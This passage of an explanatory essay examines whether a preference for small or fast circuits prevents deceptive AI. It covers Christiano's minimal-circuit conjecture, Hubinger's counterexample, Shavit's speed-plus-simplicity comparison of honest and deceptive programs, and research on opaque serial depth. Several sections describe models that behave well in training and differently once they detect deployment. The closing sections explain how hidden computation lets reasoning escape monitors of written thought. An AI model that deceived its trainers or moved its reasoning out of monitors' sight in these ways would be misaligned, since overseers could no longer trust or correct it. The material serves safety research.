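The argument is also not a proof, because it assumes that someone can find the 5,000 gates. Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how. If the agent is obfuscated, no efficient procedure can turn its circuit into a smaller one that does the same job. This rules out any proof that relies on such a procedure, and Christiano said that most of the obvious strategies are excluded as a result. A proof could still show that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to find it.

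Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was that nobody had defined a daemon precisely. One commenter considered defining it as a circuit that does more optimisation than its task requires. But if the task is to predict an agent that sometimes makes random mistakes, the smallest good predictor will leave out the mistakes. It will then pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does, so under this definition it will count as a daemon merely because it is small.

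### Counterexamples from the discussion

Another commenter imagined a circuit that predicts what Christiano would say after thinking about a question for n steps, for any n up to k. One design chains together k copies of a one-step simulation of him and adds a switch that reads the answer after copy n. Removing the switch and always reading the last copy makes the circuit smaller. Its training predictions remain correct as long as the simulated Christiano decides not to change his answer after step n. With k = 10 and n = 2, he has eight spare steps, which he can use to give a different answer whenever he recognises a question that could not have come from training.

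Someone replied that a circuit with a single copy would be smaller. This is true if one step is always enough, so the counterexample needs some training questions that take all k steps. More generally, the counterexample applies to tasks that require simulating an agent on some inputs but not on others. The circuit has to contain the agent anyway, and switching it off takes extra gates.

In another proposed counterexample, the circuit has to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. The opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games. During training, it therefore imitates a different agent that chooses a strategy whose best reply leaves a player open to the strongest counter-attack. The smallest accurate circuit also contains that agent, so a player who relies on the circuit's predictions wins during training but loses afterwards.

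In both examples, the task that the circuit has to predict includes an agent with its own aims. The examples show that a small circuit can copy such an agent, but not that a preference for small circuits would produce one when the task includes no agents.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

A third commenter used the example of evolution, which gave humans goals such as eating tasty food and making friends. The smallest circuit that spread its genes as well as humans do would probably also pursue such goals directly, because working out each action from the goal of reproducing takes more computation. It would keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped it reproduce.

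A reply in the same discussion distinguished upstream from downstream daemons. An upstream daemon pursues things that usually lead to the training objective, like people who seek tasty food. A downstream daemon pursues the training objective as a means to another goal, as a deceptively aligned model does.

Christiano's argument applies only to downstream daemons, which do extra reasoning that an engineer could remove by hard-coding its conclusion. An upstream daemon already skips that reasoning. A penalty on computation could therefore make deception less likely but a wrong objective more likely.

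The person who drew the distinction thought upstream daemons were much more common but much easier to deal with, for example by retraining the system as its circumstances change. But in the usual account, an upstream daemon turns into a downstream one as it becomes more capable, like Hubinger's agent that first wants coins now and later wants them for all time.

### Hubinger's reduction

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the conjecture is false if two assumptions hold. The argument relies on the fact that the fastest way to search for a policy usually doesn't find the fastest policy. Someone who needs to leave a building quickly takes the first reasonable route, because working out the best one would take too long. A circuit that learns a policy while it runs has the same problem. The steps are:

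1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image on the basis of some labelled examples. Each task has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards.
2. Let C be the smallest circuit that reaches a certain average score over the set. Assume that C works by learning, so for each task it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
3. Assume that for at least one of these tasks, C finds a deceptive policy.
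4. Combine all the tasks into a single large one. Each episode starts in one of the original tasks and stays there, with the same actions and rewards.
5. A circuit's expected score on the large task equals its average score over the set, so C is also the smallest circuit that reaches the required score on the large task.
6. Some episodes start in the task where C finds a deceptive policy. The large task is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

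Hubinger expects the second assumption to hold because fast searches tend to find policies that are easy to specify, and he had already argued that very simple solutions are likely to be deceptive. Penalising the circuit's computation could therefore create a simplicity prior over the policies it learns.

A commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, so it would work for any other feature of a policy. It doesn't use the assumption about learning either. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive, then the smallest circuit for some single task is too. The converse is trivial because a set can contain just one task. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, but said that learning gives a plausible reason to expect deception somewhere in the set. The case against Christiano's conjecture therefore depends on whether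 small circuits would learn, and whether what they learned would be deceptive.

### Would a small circuit learn or store its policies?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that a fast program would have the right policy built in. People use machine learning because they can't write an image classifier by hand, but the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that people could write. By Christiano's reasoning, the smallest circuit contains no unnecessary computation. Shah argued that the search for a policy is also unnecessary, so the circuit should contain only the resulting policy.

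Hubinger answered that stored policies take up gates too. If each policy takes 2,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure needs fewer gates than the stored policies once there are more than 5,000 tasks. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. He doubted anything could do much better than a method like gradient descent, because there are so many of these functions.

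Shah accepted that a lookup table would not work for an unlimited range of inputs. He still expected the fastest solution to consist of very good rules of thumb that solve each problem directly, because people resort to learning when they don't know enough to write such rules. Neither he nor Hubinger could settle this with an example of an actual smallest circuit. Hubinger's assumption is most plausible when there are many tasks with little in common except that the same learning method works on all of them.

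### Is the search for small circuits to blame?

A later commenter on *Open question* called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, since a smallest circuit might learn internally and so produce a deceptive optimiser. The commenter then asked whether the search for small circuits can itself cause the deception, or is always an "innocent bystander" while something else causes it. In Hubinger's example, the deceptive policy comes from learning inside the circuit, and that learning doesn't select for small policies.

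If searching for small solutions is safe in itself, developers might be able to get a model's internal learning to search for them too. Suppose a model makes a long-range forecast by training a second model internally, and a human evaluator cannot check the forecast directly. An evaluator who knows why a search for small solutions is safer will trust its forecasts more than those from an unrestricted search. Training on these evaluations would reward the first model for using the safer search. The commenter did not know whether this could be repeated at every level, but thought Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage researchers from pursuing the general approach.

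Another possible solution is to let each gate send its output to only one other gate. Parts that solve different tasks then can't share gates, so the whole circuit is smallest only if each part is the smallest for its own task. If small circuits are safe, every part would then be safe too. But such a circuit must recalculate a result each time it needs it, which would make most useful programs enormous and might prevent the circuit from generalising at all.

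### Penalising both length and time

A speed prior is a bias towards solutions that need little computation. Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define it as a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that cannot be computed efficiently. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, their version is computable, but computing it takes doubly exponential time. A quantity like 2^(2ⁿ) already has 309 digits at n = 10. AI safety researchers use the term more loosely for any penalty on computation.

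Since real training also favours short descriptions, Yonadav Shavit (2022), in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, considered both penalties together. He compared three programs that share the same planning procedure and knowledge of the world:

- The honest program stores a good substitute for the training objective and pursues it.
- The simple deceptive program stores only a very short objective of its own. In every episode, it works out that it should do what training rewards, and what that is.
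- The fast deceptive program stores both objectives and a test for whether training is over. For example, it might check whether anyone has published the factors of a number that is currently too large to factor.

As an invented example, suppose the substitute objective takes 5,000 bits, the short objective 50, the test 300, and the instruction to take the outside world into account 100. Suppose also that planning takes a million steps, retrieving a stored objective takes 1,000, running the test takes 10,000, and working out what training rewards takes 601,000.

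| Program | Bits, apart from the shared parts | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Simple deceptive | 150 | 1,601,000 |
| Fast deceptive | 5,350 | 1,011,000 |

The fast deceptive program is both longer and slower than the honest one, so no mixture of the two penalties favours it. The simple deceptive program is 4,850 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 600,000 more steps. It wins only if training penalises each bit more than about 124 times as heavily as each step.

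Shavit expected real training to favour the honest program because rediscovering a fact by search requires considering many wrong candidates first. As evidence, he cited chess programs, where a few years of improvements to rules of thumb match an exponential increase in computing power. He called this intuition vague and asked others to investigate how much computing power such rules can replace.

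His argument covers only deception that arises because the prior favours it. A model could still keep a goal from early in training and learn to protect it. The honest program can also be pseudo-aligned.

### Objections to the combined prior

Eight weeks earlier, Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) had raised several problems for this approach, including memory that lasts across episodes. If the simple deceptive program can save its conclusion about what training rewards and reuse it for 1,000 episodes, the 600,000 extra steps shrink to about 600 per episode. The prior then favours it if a bit is worth more than about 0.12 steps. Shavit accepted that his argument fails when a network has such memory, and recommended avoiding it.

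A strong penalty on computation also leads to poor generalisation. Hubinger imagines training a program to predict how balls bounce in a box, using data in which only neighbouring balls collide. A short program checks every pair for collisions, while a fast one checks only neighbours and fails once the balls have mixed. Too strong a penalty produces a lookup table, while too weak a penalty still favours the simple deceptive program. Nobody knows how to choose the right strength in advance.

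One of Shavit's critics argued that a competent planner must understand its environment anyway, so it would need hardly any extra time to work out what the training process rewards. Shavit replied that an honest program could then save bits in the same way, by storing only the instruction to find out what the environment rewards and do it. This program is much like Hubinger's pointer model. The critic thought that a goal such as "I want X" might still be shorter than this instruction, so the argument again depends on how many bits a pointer needs.

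Another critic, like Belrose and Pope, doubted that training would produce a general planning procedure with a replaceable goal. Shavit thought his argument was stronger if planning and goals were mixed together, because a deceptive model would then need more space and time for its additional goal.

Hubinger remained sceptical that a speed prior could solve the problem alone. He still thought that moving towards one would probably make training safer, though it might reduce performance somewhat.

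### Fixed depth is a limit, not a price

A standard network runs all its layers on every input, so an algorithm that needs half the layers takes as much time as one that needs them all. Training therefore does not directly favour the shallower algorithm. It may do so indirectly, as Vendrov argued about search, if the network can use the spare capacity to improve its answers.

A network deep enough for its hardest task has spare layers on easier ones, much as the simulated Christiano had eight spare steps. To reduce this slack, Shavit suggested starting with a recurrent network that runs only a few times before each action, and allowing more runs only until it performs well. The honest program should then fit within the limit before the simple deceptive one does. But the hardest tasks would still determine the limit, leaving room for extra reasoning on the rest.

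The limit on one forward pass is also a limit on depth rather than size. Christiano's conjecture is about the total number of gates, whereas depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. A large model can do an enormous amount of computation in few sequential steps by doing much of it in parallel.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this limit measurable in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read, such as a word in its written reasoning. Adding up n numbers counts as about log₂ n steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs. By this method, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest.

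If some widely believed conjectures are true, circuits with very low depth cannot solve certain planning problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. The theory describes what happens as problems grow, so we can't use it to work out how much planning fits into 10,000 steps. Leela's chess network has only 15 layers, yet it shows signs of looking several moves ahead.

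### Designs that relax the limit

A model that writes out its reasoning can do far more steps in sequence, but it has to pass through text between one forward pass and the next. Some newer designs remove this bottleneck. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d numbers per token, and S tokens of context:

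depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. The table applies the formula to an invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, and then changes one feature at a time.

| Model | Approximate opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 8,600 |
| Twice as wide | 9,000 |
| Twice as many layers | 17,200 |
| All 100 layers run four times in a loop | 34,400 |
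| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as hidden numbers instead of words | 8,600,000 |

Making a model wider hardly changes its depth, while passing on hidden numbers for 1,000 steps multiplies its depth by 1,000. If a model can save hidden numbers between conversations and keep processing them later, its architecture sets no limit on depth.

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that no open model with written reasoning exceeds a depth of 17,000 and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Information about closed models is limited, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth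 may have contributed, but say the cause is unclear.

The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises many tokens at once over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard model if people cannot interpret what passes between the steps, but 1.1 times if they can.

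If a model with low opaque depth needs a long chain of reasoning to deceive, it would have to write some of that reasoning down, where a monitor might notice it. Low opaque depth does not make training prefer honest models, which is what Christiano hoped a preference for small circuits would do. Monitoring the written reasoning would not catch a model that needs only a few steps to decide how to behave. The measure also counts text as readable because of how the model learned to produce it, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to understand.

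Developers sometimes penalise long written reasoning during training. This resembles a speed prior, but it applies only to the reasoning that people can read. A model can still use the full depth of each forward pass without penalty, so the training may encourage it to do more of its reasoning there.
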